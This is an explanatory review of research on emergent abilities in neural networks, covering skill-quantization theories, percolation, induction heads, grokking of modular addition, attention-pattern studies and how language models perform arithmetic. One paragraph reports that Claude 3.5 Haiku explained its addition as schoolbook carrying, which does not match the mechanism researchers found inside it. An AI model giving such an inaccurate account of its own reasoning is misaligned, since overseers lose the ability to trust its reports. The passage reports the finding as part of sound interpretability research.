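The table shows this calculation for $a = 1$. Its last column is based on the assumption that a network needs 1,000 examples of a skill to learn it.

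| Skills learned | Share of predictions that need the latest skill | Share that need a skill still missing | Training examples required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% | 1,600 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 6% | 160,000 |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.6% | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 0.00006% | 0.06% | 1.6 billion |

The model learns the hundredth skill all at once, but so few predictions need it that the average loss barely changes. On a test where every problem needs this skill, the model would go from failure to success at the same moment. If a benchmark draws on many skills, its score jumps when they are close together in the order and rises gradually when they are far apart.

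To derive scaling laws from skills, Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters. The number of skills is then proportional to $N$, and the loss above the floor falls as $N^{-a}$. If text is the limiting factor, that loss falls as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$, because each new skill is rarer than the last and more text is needed before it appears often enough to be learned. With $a = 1$, going from 10 skills to 100 takes ten times the parameters but a hundred times the text.

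If smooth improvement is made of separate skills, that could explain why GPT-3's ability to add has a threshold, but not why the threshold falls where it does. If addition were the $k$-th skill and each skill took $C$ parameters, a network would learn to add once it had $kC$ parameters. Nobody knows $k$ or $C$, so nobody could have calculated that the threshold would be 13 billion parameters.

### Parity puzzles and Pythia

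Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task. They trained a network to report whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string of 100 zeros and ones was odd or even. The task had 500 versions, each with its own three positions. The input indicated which version applied, but the network had to learn which positions mattered. The researchers made some versions far more common than others, with $a = 0.4$.

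On any one version, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. Networks generally learned the more common versions first, and the average loss over all 500 versions fell as a power law. The exponents were not quite as predicted. Rare versions took less extra training than the theory implies, so the loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. The experiment shows that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. It can't show that language works this way, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

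For language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. Some tokens had a loss that dropped at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call the first kind of token "monogenic", meaning that it depends on one skill, and the second "polygenic", meaning that it depends on many.

The theory is hard to refute with both terms available, because a sharp drop counts as one skill arriving and a gradual decline as a series of them. The paper calls the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption" and allows that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. It used only one training run for each model size, so some of the sharp drops could also be noise.

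The researchers then tried to find the skills inside a model. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated for each one the direction in which training on it would shift the model's parameters. They grouped tokens with similar directions, since predicting them probably relies on the same parts of the network. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued a numbered sequence.

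If these groups are the skills, their sizes should follow the power law. Pythia's loss had an exponent of 0.083, so a log-log plot of group size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which Michaud and colleagues cautiously count as agreement.

The agreement is very weak, because an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any value of $a$ from 0.04 to 0.44. At 0.44, a network would need about five times as many skills to halve its avoidable loss, and at 0.04 it would need more than 30 million times as many. When the researchers tried the same method on the parity puzzles, where they knew the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The paper has no other measurement of how often text uses each skill, so the third assumption has not been established for language.

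### Checking one exponent against the other

The theory also predicts that if the parameter exponent is $a$, the text exponent should be $a/(a+1)$, which is always smaller. Researchers can test this prediction without finding any skills.

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for text. From the parameter exponent, the theory predicts 0.25 for text, while some rival theories predict that the two exponents are equal. Michaud and colleagues noted that the published figures were slightly closer to their own prediction, though they thought the results across studies were too messy to decide the matter. Equal exponents fit the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues much better. With the corrected parameter exponent of 0.35, the theory predicts 0.26 for text, but the corrected text exponent is 0.37.

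*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem: the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It offers a "Domino" model in which, with certain optimisers, the time needed to learn $n$ skills is proportional to $n$, which makes the exponents for size and training time equal. The paper doesn't claim that this fully describes how networks scale, and the Domino model still starts from a list of skills. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) replaces the assumed power law for how often skills are used with an assumed fixed relation between a network's error and the number of useful steps it has taken from one internal algorithm to another.

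### How one skill arrives

The quantization model treats the arrival of a skill as instantaneous. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out its course over time for the parity puzzles. In their simplified network, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_k u_k v_k\, g_k(x)$$

Here $g_k$ is a ready-made function that solves version $k$ of the puzzle and gives zero for every other version. Training adjusts only the numbers $u_k$ and $v_k$. Their product, $R_k$, is the strength of the skill, which should reach 1. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $T$ the training time, then:

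$$R_k(T) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{R_k(0)} - 1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k T}}$$

This curve is S-shaped because of the multiplication. Training changes $u_k$ in proportion to $v_k$, and $v_k$ in proportion to $u_k$. While both are close to zero, both grow slowly. As one grows, the other grows faster, so the process speeds up until the answers are nearly right. A skill that starts at a strength of one millionth stays below 5% strength for about two-thirds of the time it takes to reach 95%.

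In the formula, a skill that comes up half as often takes twice as long to learn. With $a = 0.6$, the value in the main experiment, the fifth skill should take 13 times as long as the first.

A real network is not given $g_k$ and must find the three positions itself. To account for this, Nam and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer networks on a single skill and fitted one correction for each resource. Learning was 22 times slower than with the skill built in, and a network needed about 800 examples of the skill to learn it and four neurons to represent it. They then used these corrections, without further fitting, to predict when networks would learn each of five skills. The formula implies that a network needs about 1,350 training examples to master the most common skill and about 17,700 to master the rarest.

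The predictions were mostly accurate. Compared with them, real networks took longer to perfect a skill and improved more abruptly as the amount of data grew. Small networks sometimes used their neurons to learn a rare skill before a common one. The times at which a transformer learned the same puzzles followed the predicted power law.

This explains why a score can rise suddenly rather than gradually, because the S-curve follows from how the layers of a network multiply one another. The researchers also knew the frequencies and made predictions from them, which the quantization model does not do for language. But $g_k$ is the finished skill, and the model reduces everything a network does to discover the right three positions to a factor of 22, which came from observing a network do it. The model also keeps the skills entirely separate, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture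 complex interactions between them, such as those that long addition needs for its carries.

### When scattered facts join up

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* derives a threshold from the structure of the training text. The researchers invented a language with 900 people and things, 18,000 properties, and strict rules about which go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a small GPT-type network on sentences in this language and tested it on tasks such as unscrambling sentences. Large language models have also improved suddenly on this kind of task.

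The network learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to always doing so. Its unscrambling scores rose shortly afterwards. It began to learn which descriptions suit which things only later. It could have got at most about 20% of these right from memory alone, but it reached 30 to 35%, so it must have inferred some pairings it had never seen.

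The theory treats this inference as following a chain of links. Suppose the text mentions a tall man, a stoic man and a stoic lawyer. "Lawyer" is linked to "stoic", "stoic" to "man" and "man" to "tall", so a lawyer can probably be tall, even if no sentence says so. With few links, the words form many small islands, and most such chains don't exist. Mathematicians who study percolation, the way connections spread through a network, have shown that a large cluster forms quite suddenly when random links between $E$ things and $K$ properties number about

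$$\sqrt{E \times K}$$

For 900 things and 18,000 properties, that is about 4,000 links out of 16 million conceivable pairs.

The theory therefore predicts that if a language has four times as many properties, the network will need twice as much training before it starts to generalise. The experiments with descriptions matched this prediction, but the threshold for unscrambling rose in proportion to $K^{1.5}$, so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. When the researchers doubled the number of things, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The researchers cannot explain this, though they suspect that unscrambling also depends on other mechanisms.

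This theory comes closest of all these to the physics of magnets, because it identifies a structure in the data and uses it to predict how the threshold will move. It describes what the network could infer if it followed a chain of links, but not how it would follow one. The theory also keeps the network's size fixed and places the threshold in the amount of training. To apply the theory to GPT-3, someone would have to identify the things and links in three-digit addition.

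### Combinations of skills

Understanding the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators requires several skills, including working out what a pronoun refers to, following cause and effect, and knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, built a theory on the idea that ordinary text mixes skills in this way. They take the scaling laws as given, without trying to explain them, and ask what the fall in loss implies about skills.

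They assume that a model's avoidable loss closely tracks its mistakes on simple comprehension questions about the text. For instance, a model that splits its probability between the two answers to the question of who feared violence has a loss that a human reader would avoid. The key assumption is that each piece of text needs a fixed number of skills, drawn at random and independently of one another.

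When texts combine skills at random, a model that lacks many skills can't confine its mistakes to a few texts. If each text needs eight skills and the model is weak at a fifth of all skills, about 83% of texts will need at least one weak skill, so the weakness would raise the loss. By the paper's basic theorem, a model that fails on 10% of such texts must, for at least 80% of skills, succeed on at least 69% of the texts that use each one. With 16 skills per text, the guarantee rises to 76%. Arora and Goyal infer that complex text should teach skills better than simple text at the same loss. This fits what many experts believe, but Arora and Goyal knew of no study that had tested it.

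We can extend the argument from single skills to combinations. If we join two texts and count the result as a failure when the model fails on either half, the failure rate at most doubles. The joined text contains 16 random skills, which we can also treat as eight random pairs. If the model's loss then halves, it fails on joined texts no more often than it used to fail on single ones, and the same theorem gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills.

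Under the original Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in model size and training text roughly halves the avoidable loss. Three such increases should therefore make a model as good at sets of eight skills as it was at single skills. If there are 10,000 skills, there are more than 10²⁷ sets of eight, far more than 10 trillion tokens of text could include, so the model must be able to handle combinations it has never seen.

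Later in 2023, Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, published Skill-Mix, a test for this ability. The testers pick several skills at random from a list and ask a chatbot for a short text that uses all of them. Even for small sets of skills, the number of possible combinations soon exceeds what the training text could contain. The team judged that GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and took this as a sign that it was combining skills in new ways.

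The result counts against the narrow version of Roitblat's paraphrase hypothesis, but it isn't strong evidence for this particular theory. Any theory in which models can reuse what they learn would predict some success, and the test doesn't check whether each halving of the loss doubles the number of skills a model can combine. The answers are also hard to mark. In an example from the 2023 theory paper, a chatbot had to illustrate four skills, including logical reasoning and a simple understanding of physics. It wrote about a man, John, watching a sunset, then said that the sunset showed an understanding of physics and that John's calm showed logical reasoning. Whether this answer passes might depend on how strict the marker is.

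The assumption that skills mix randomly is also doubtful, because legal vocabulary tends to occur with legal reasoning, and column addition with other arithmetic. Arora and Goyal allow for separate groups of texts, such as science or finance, but they say their theory can't predict how fast a model improves within each group. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular skill. If there are 10,000 skills and each text needs eight, only 0.08% of texts involve addition, and a model could fail on all of them without contradicting the theorem.

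The theory also predicts gradual improvement, which Arora and Goyal call "slow emergence", so it isn't meant to explain jumps. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) changes the theory to produce them. It builds advanced skills from concepts and simpler skills instead of directly from text, and counts a language model as able to do a task when a path links every pair of skills the task needs. As in percolation, these paths appear abruptly, this time as the language model grows. But nobody programs such a hierarchy into a language model, so researchers would have to show that one exists there.

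### Mathematical theories of 2026

Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) surveys the mathematics of deep learning and lists skill quantization and sparse parity among the solvable models of emergence. Zhao deliberately avoids claiming original discoveries, and the book is mainly useful for distinguishing proven theorems from proof sketches and observed regularities.

In *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) claim new theorems. They write a model's performance as a function of the amount of data and the number of parameters and training steps. They define emergent intelligence as the limit of this function as all three grow without bound, so under this definition no intelligence emerges if the limit doesn't exist.

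A language model is a stack of similar blocks, so the main question is what happens as the stack gets deeper. Shu and colleagues prove that the stack settles towards a limit under two conditions, which are also necessary:

- Beyond some depth, no block may increase the distance between two inputs. If every block stretched distances by 10%, a stack of 100 could magnify a small difference nearly 14,000 times.
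- The blocks must become more and more alike, fast enough that the sum of their remaining differences is finite.

They add that emergence occurs only in the borderline case, where the limiting block has a maximum stretch of exactly 1. They use these and some more general conditions to derive power laws for model size and data, and an exponential law for training steps. They conclude that designs like GPT-2's have a limit, unlike those like GPT-1's, and report supporting experiments.

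These results could help engineers design deep networks that train stably, but they don't explain emergent abilities in the sense of Wei and colleagues. All eight GPT-3 models use essentially the design of GPT-2, so the theory's result is the same for the smallest, which couldn't add, and the largest, which could. A quantity can also approach a limit without jumping, as $1/N$ approaches zero when $N$ grows. The theorems are about whether a limit exists, and the link between that limit and intelligence is made by definition, not proved.

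## What has been found inside models when an ability appears?

Theories built on lists of skills mostly assume that a network can acquire each skill. To find out how this happens, researchers examine the network's parts before and after an ability appears, and test what those parts do by removing or replacing them. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, has produced detailed accounts of a few simple abilities, mostly in small networks.

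Much of what has been found concerns attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token. An attention head updates each list by mixing in information from earlier tokens, and its parameters determine how much each one contributes. A layer contains several heads, usually followed by a block of neurons that processes each token's list separately.

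### Copying what came next last time

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of attention heads that together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is "red fox blue owl red". The heads arrive at "fox" as follows:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each token's list a record of the token before it. The list for "fox" now records that "red" came just before.
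2. At the final "red", a head in a later layer gives most of its attention to a token whose record matches "red". That token is "fox".
3. The later head copies "fox" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. The steps work just as well on random strings of tokens, so the heads follow a rule rather than a stored list of phrases. In a standard transformer, the steps need two layers because the second uses the result of the first.

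Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This gap was below 0.15 early in training, then grew quickly to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. With a gap of 0.4, the model's typical probability for the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

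The models also made new mistakes that suggested copying. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, they got better at completing the name "Dursleys" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Something else could have developed at the same time and caused the improvement, so the team ran two further experiments. In the first, it changed the network's design so that a single layer could match on the previous token. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. In the second, the team removed individual heads from small trained models. In models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads. The team did not run the removal experiment on its largest models and had only about 15 saved copies of each from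 training, so the evidence for those models is only a correlation.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same coincidence in a small network trained on an artificial task. The loss fell suddenly as the induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct link between the first layer's heads and the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so nearly all of the direct contribution to the output came from the second layer's heads.

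Induction heads explain a sudden gain during training, but they don't explain GPT-3's threshold. They formed in models with as few as 13 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the smallest GPT-3. The gap in loss also ended up about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, but this gap measures how much any earlier text helps, not how well a model learns to add from 50 solved examples. Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy, such as one that matched words across English, French and German. Such heads may be part of what larger models gain, but nobody has shown that they account for the rise in addition scores.

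### Adding on a circle

The most complete account concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, where five hours after 9 is 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had the numbers wrap around at 113, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113, or 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

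The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the new ones jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Roitblat's comparison with spontaneous generation suggests that researchers should know what was kept out of the training data, and in this experiment they knew exactly which sums had been.

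By examining the parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds:

1. It converts each number into an angle around a circle, stored as a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines these to get the angle for the sum, using identities such as $\cos(wa + wb) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$.
3. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is highest when the angle for $c$ matches the angle for the sum.

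Leaving out the weight on each term, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \quad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

Here $k$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes $a+b-c$ equal to 113, so all five cosines reach their maximum of 1 and the score is 5. With $k = 14$ alone, the wrong answer 21 would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The other four terms bring its total down to about 1.4 out of 5, so the network needs several values of $k$ to tell the answers apart.

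This formula, with fitted weights, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers deleted everything except the terms with these five values of $k$, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five values made the network perform much worse. The network therefore has the short, predictive description that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell require for emergence.

Once they knew the procedure, Nanda and colleagues could go back and measure how much of it was present at each stage of training:

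| Passes through the training sums | Change inside the network | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training sums | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular procedure gradually forms | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Rises to nearly 100% |

The circular procedure had formed well before the score jumped, and the jump came as the network lost its memorised answers. The cause was weight decay, a common training rule that steadily pulls every parameter towards zero. Memorisation and the circular procedure both answer the training sums, but the circular procedure does so with smaller parameters, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the score never jumped.

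This resembles the switch Gwern had suggested for addition, although here the pressure came from weight decay rather than a growing list of sums. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that later researchers used the idea of two competing methods to predict new effects and confirmed them. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the procedure goes back to memorising when it trains on too few examples.

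*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the switch as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. The evidence shows that the network computes sums it has never seen. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what else the word requires, since this network can only add numbers modulo 113.

Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that they couldn't predict when the jump would come. They could track progress only because they had already studied the finished procedure and knew which five values of $k$ to look for. The jump in their main experiment came from training one network for longer, so it doesn't show what a larger network would have done.

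### Learning where to attend

In June 2026, Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues at New York University looked for similar changes in language models trained on ordinary text. Their paper, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, uses Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size they had ten training runs that differed in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters. Each run had 154 checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

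They tested four simple abilities:

- **Copying:** finish the second copy of a string of tokens.
- **Repetition:** complete "atten-" with "tion" after "attention" has appeared in the text.
- **Pattern completion:** give the next entry in a numbered list.
- **Indirect objects:** in a sentence about John giving something to Mary, name Mary as the person who receives it.

An ability counted as present if the model gave the correct token the highest probability at the end of training. Some of the smaller models learned to copy, but others that differed only in their seeds never did. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded. Larger models also learned each ability earlier on average.

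In the training runs the paper plots, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't have created these jumps. At the same point in training, some attention heads changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens. For copying, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much as in Olsson and colleagues' induction heads.

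To test whether the attention patterns caused the leap, the researchers took the last checkpoint before an ability appeared and the first one after. They ran the earlier model with one head's attention pattern replaced by the later model's, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. Simultaneously replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects recovered most of the ability. The rest of the earlier model could evidently already use the information, but its heads had not yet learned which tokens to get it from.

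The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same example they then tested, so some improvement was to be expected. They used a single example for most tests because the timing of the leap varied between examples. In a check on copying in the largest models, pairs of examples shared an average of 23% of their chosen heads, compared with about 5% by chance. In one run the overlap was only 7%. The models seem to reuse some heads, but they don't have one fixed set for copying everything.

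Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks for which they knew the right attention pattern in advance. In one task, each digit of the answer depended on three of the 16 digits in the question. The loss stayed flat for long periods, and each drop came when the network had learned which three digits mattered for one more digit of the answer. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right pattern, the network learned the task almost at once. In another task, the rule stayed the same as the text got longer, but once the text was long enough, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Nudging the heads towards the right pattern solved that problem too.

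Adding heads made learning faster on both tasks. The researchers suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern, so adding heads makes it more likely that at least one will. With a hypothetical 5% chance per head, at least one would succeed 34% of the time in a network with 8 heads and 96% of the time in one with 64.

This is one of the few concrete proposals for how size helps a network acquire an ability. It also shows why size alone is too crude a measure. On the three-digit task, adding layers did not help, and a network with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the task at all within 10,000 steps. A different type of network, MLP-Mixer, learned the same task about ten times faster than a transformer. On the second task, extra layers helped, and the transformer did better than MLP-Mixer.

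The language models in this study all had fewer than a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether larger models acquire harder abilities in the same way.

### The same model trained again

Zhao, Qin and colleagues had already found a role for chance in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make the task easier, they gave the networks markers for each digit's position and had them write the answer backwards. At each network size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed.

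At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share in the successful group rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the loss. This is evidence that smoother scoring does not always remove the jumps.

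Most charts of emergence show one training run per size. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a smaller model has a 40% chance of learning a skill and a larger one has a 60% chance. Someone who trains each model once would see one of these results:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | What the chart would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 36% | The ability emerged |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 24% | Both sizes are enough |
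| Fails | Fails | 24% | Neither size is enough |
| Succeeds | Fails | 16% | Size made the model worse |

The most likely result looks like a threshold between the two sizes, although the chance of success rose by only 20 percentage points. The addition experiment also had a real minimum size. One-layer networks failed at every width, and when the researchers varied depth, successful runs first appeared at three layers. But this minimum was below the size at which most runs succeeded, so it could easily have appeared in the wrong place on a chart with one run per size.

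Because training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two trained Qwen2.5 models, reset their final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better every time, as did the smaller model when MMLU questions made up more than 20% of the mixture.

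These results mostly show whether a model had relearned how to give a multiple-choice answer, since a model can score 25% without knowing the subject. They fit the earlier finding that practice with the format lowers the MMLU threshold. They also show that more relevant text can make success more likely, just as a larger network can.

Making a network larger doesn't always make it more likely to learn the correct rule. In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the two rules, so they followed neither consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the word-order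 rule.

These experiments suggest that scale changes the probability that training will produce a particular mechanism. Scale would still be a cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never develop it. But it is less certain that GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to begin adding, because the published results come from one run at each size. With another seed, the 6.7-billion-parameter model might have done better or the 13-billion-parameter model worse, and nobody knows how much the scores would have varied. The 13-billion-parameter model's partial success on three-digit sums, 8.4% of which it got right, may also mean that learning to add involved several mechanisms.

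### How language models do sums

The circular procedure was found in a network that only did addition. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined ordinary language models: Llama 3 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems like "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of each model's internal activity with activity from a different problem, to see which replacements changed the answer.

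In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text. From about the middle of the network onwards, blocks of neurons at that position build up the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, are needed for most of the model's performance on an operation.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the problem. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within some range. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics", meaning a set of rough rules that work together. No one rule gives the answer to 226 − 68. But if one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another does so for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers from 140 to 160, only 158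 fits all three.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types by the patterns they responded to. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The drop was partial because other rules still supported the right answer. The model had plenty of relevant rules for the problems it got wrong, but on average they supported the right answer slightly less.

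Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimates the sum, and the other uses something like a small table to find that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which isn't what the researchers found inside it.

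This method can get the carry right without working it out. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so an estimate of 88 to 97 and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. For 348 + 276, an estimate of 618 to 627 and a last digit of 4 would give 624. An estimate ten too low would give 614, the same answer as failing to carry the 1. The carrying mistakes that Brown and colleagues saw in GPT-3 therefore suggest that it was computing its answers, but not that it was carrying digits.

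The two accounts are largely compatible, since a rule about the size of the result and a rule about its last digit could both belong in the bag of heuristics. They differ mainly in how organised the rules appear to be, which may reflect the models or the methods. Anthropic's researchers traced the steps through a simplified stand-in for the real network, while Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into types they defined themselves. Nikankin and colleagues also say that their models treat a number like 226 as a single token, and that a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

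Neither account supports the narrow version of Roitblat's paraphrase hypothesis. A neuron that responds to every result from 150 to 180 isn't storing one remembered sum. In Claude, the table for last digits was also active in text with no written sum, for example when the model predicted the year of a journal volume.

Both accounts fit the broad version, in which models rely on learned language patterns. But a set of rules that gives correct answers to sums the model has never seen is a way of adding, even though it isn't a general method that works for numbers of any length and may be less reliable than the one taught in school.

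### Filling in the second line

The miracle objection compares "emergence" to a cartoon derivation whose second step is a miracle. For modular addition, researchers can now explain that step. Weight decay drives the model to switch from memorised sums to the circular procedure. The objection fails for this ability because the explanation doesn't need the word "emergence".

Researchers know the steps involved in induction heads and can make the heads form earlier by changing the network's design. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. No such law is known for GPT-3's addition, but this one applies to a network simplified to make the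 mathematics possible.

Researchers can only partly explain how ordinary addition emerges. Nikankin and colleagues tracked the rules through Pythia's training and found that they built up gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method. However, the analysis began with the first checkpoint that was already good at arithmetic, so it shows how the mechanism developed after the ability appeared, but not how it first arose. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis on GPT-3, because the company never released the model's parameters.

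*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on naming a thing from its description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The 70-billion-parameter model was right 75% of the time after one solved example and 88% after 24. From the middle layers onwards, its internal activity had a structure in which the relations between concepts stayed much the same whichever examples the prompt contained. Removing or transplanting that part of the activity showed that the model's answers depended on it. But this study, too, covered only finished models, so it can't show when in training the structure formed or whether its formation brought a new ability.

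*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that research on sudden changes in language models mostly records what changed and offers little insight into why. It calls for explanations based on comparing a model before and after a change, testing the suspected cause directly, and using controls to rule out ordinary drift during training. Baherwani and colleagues come close to this by transplanting attention patterns. A good control would be to transplant patterns between two neighbouring checkpoints where no ability appeared.

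Most of these explanations also came after the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive their measures of progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Howe's registered forecasts are an exception, but they also required a mechanism that was already known. Roitblat asked for a theory of how a program that predicts words could come to reason, and copying strings and adding numbers are much simpler than reasoning. To extend these methods to reasoning, researchers would need checkpoints from several training runs of a much larger model. Nikankin and colleagues had to use Pythia to study training because its checkpoints are public.
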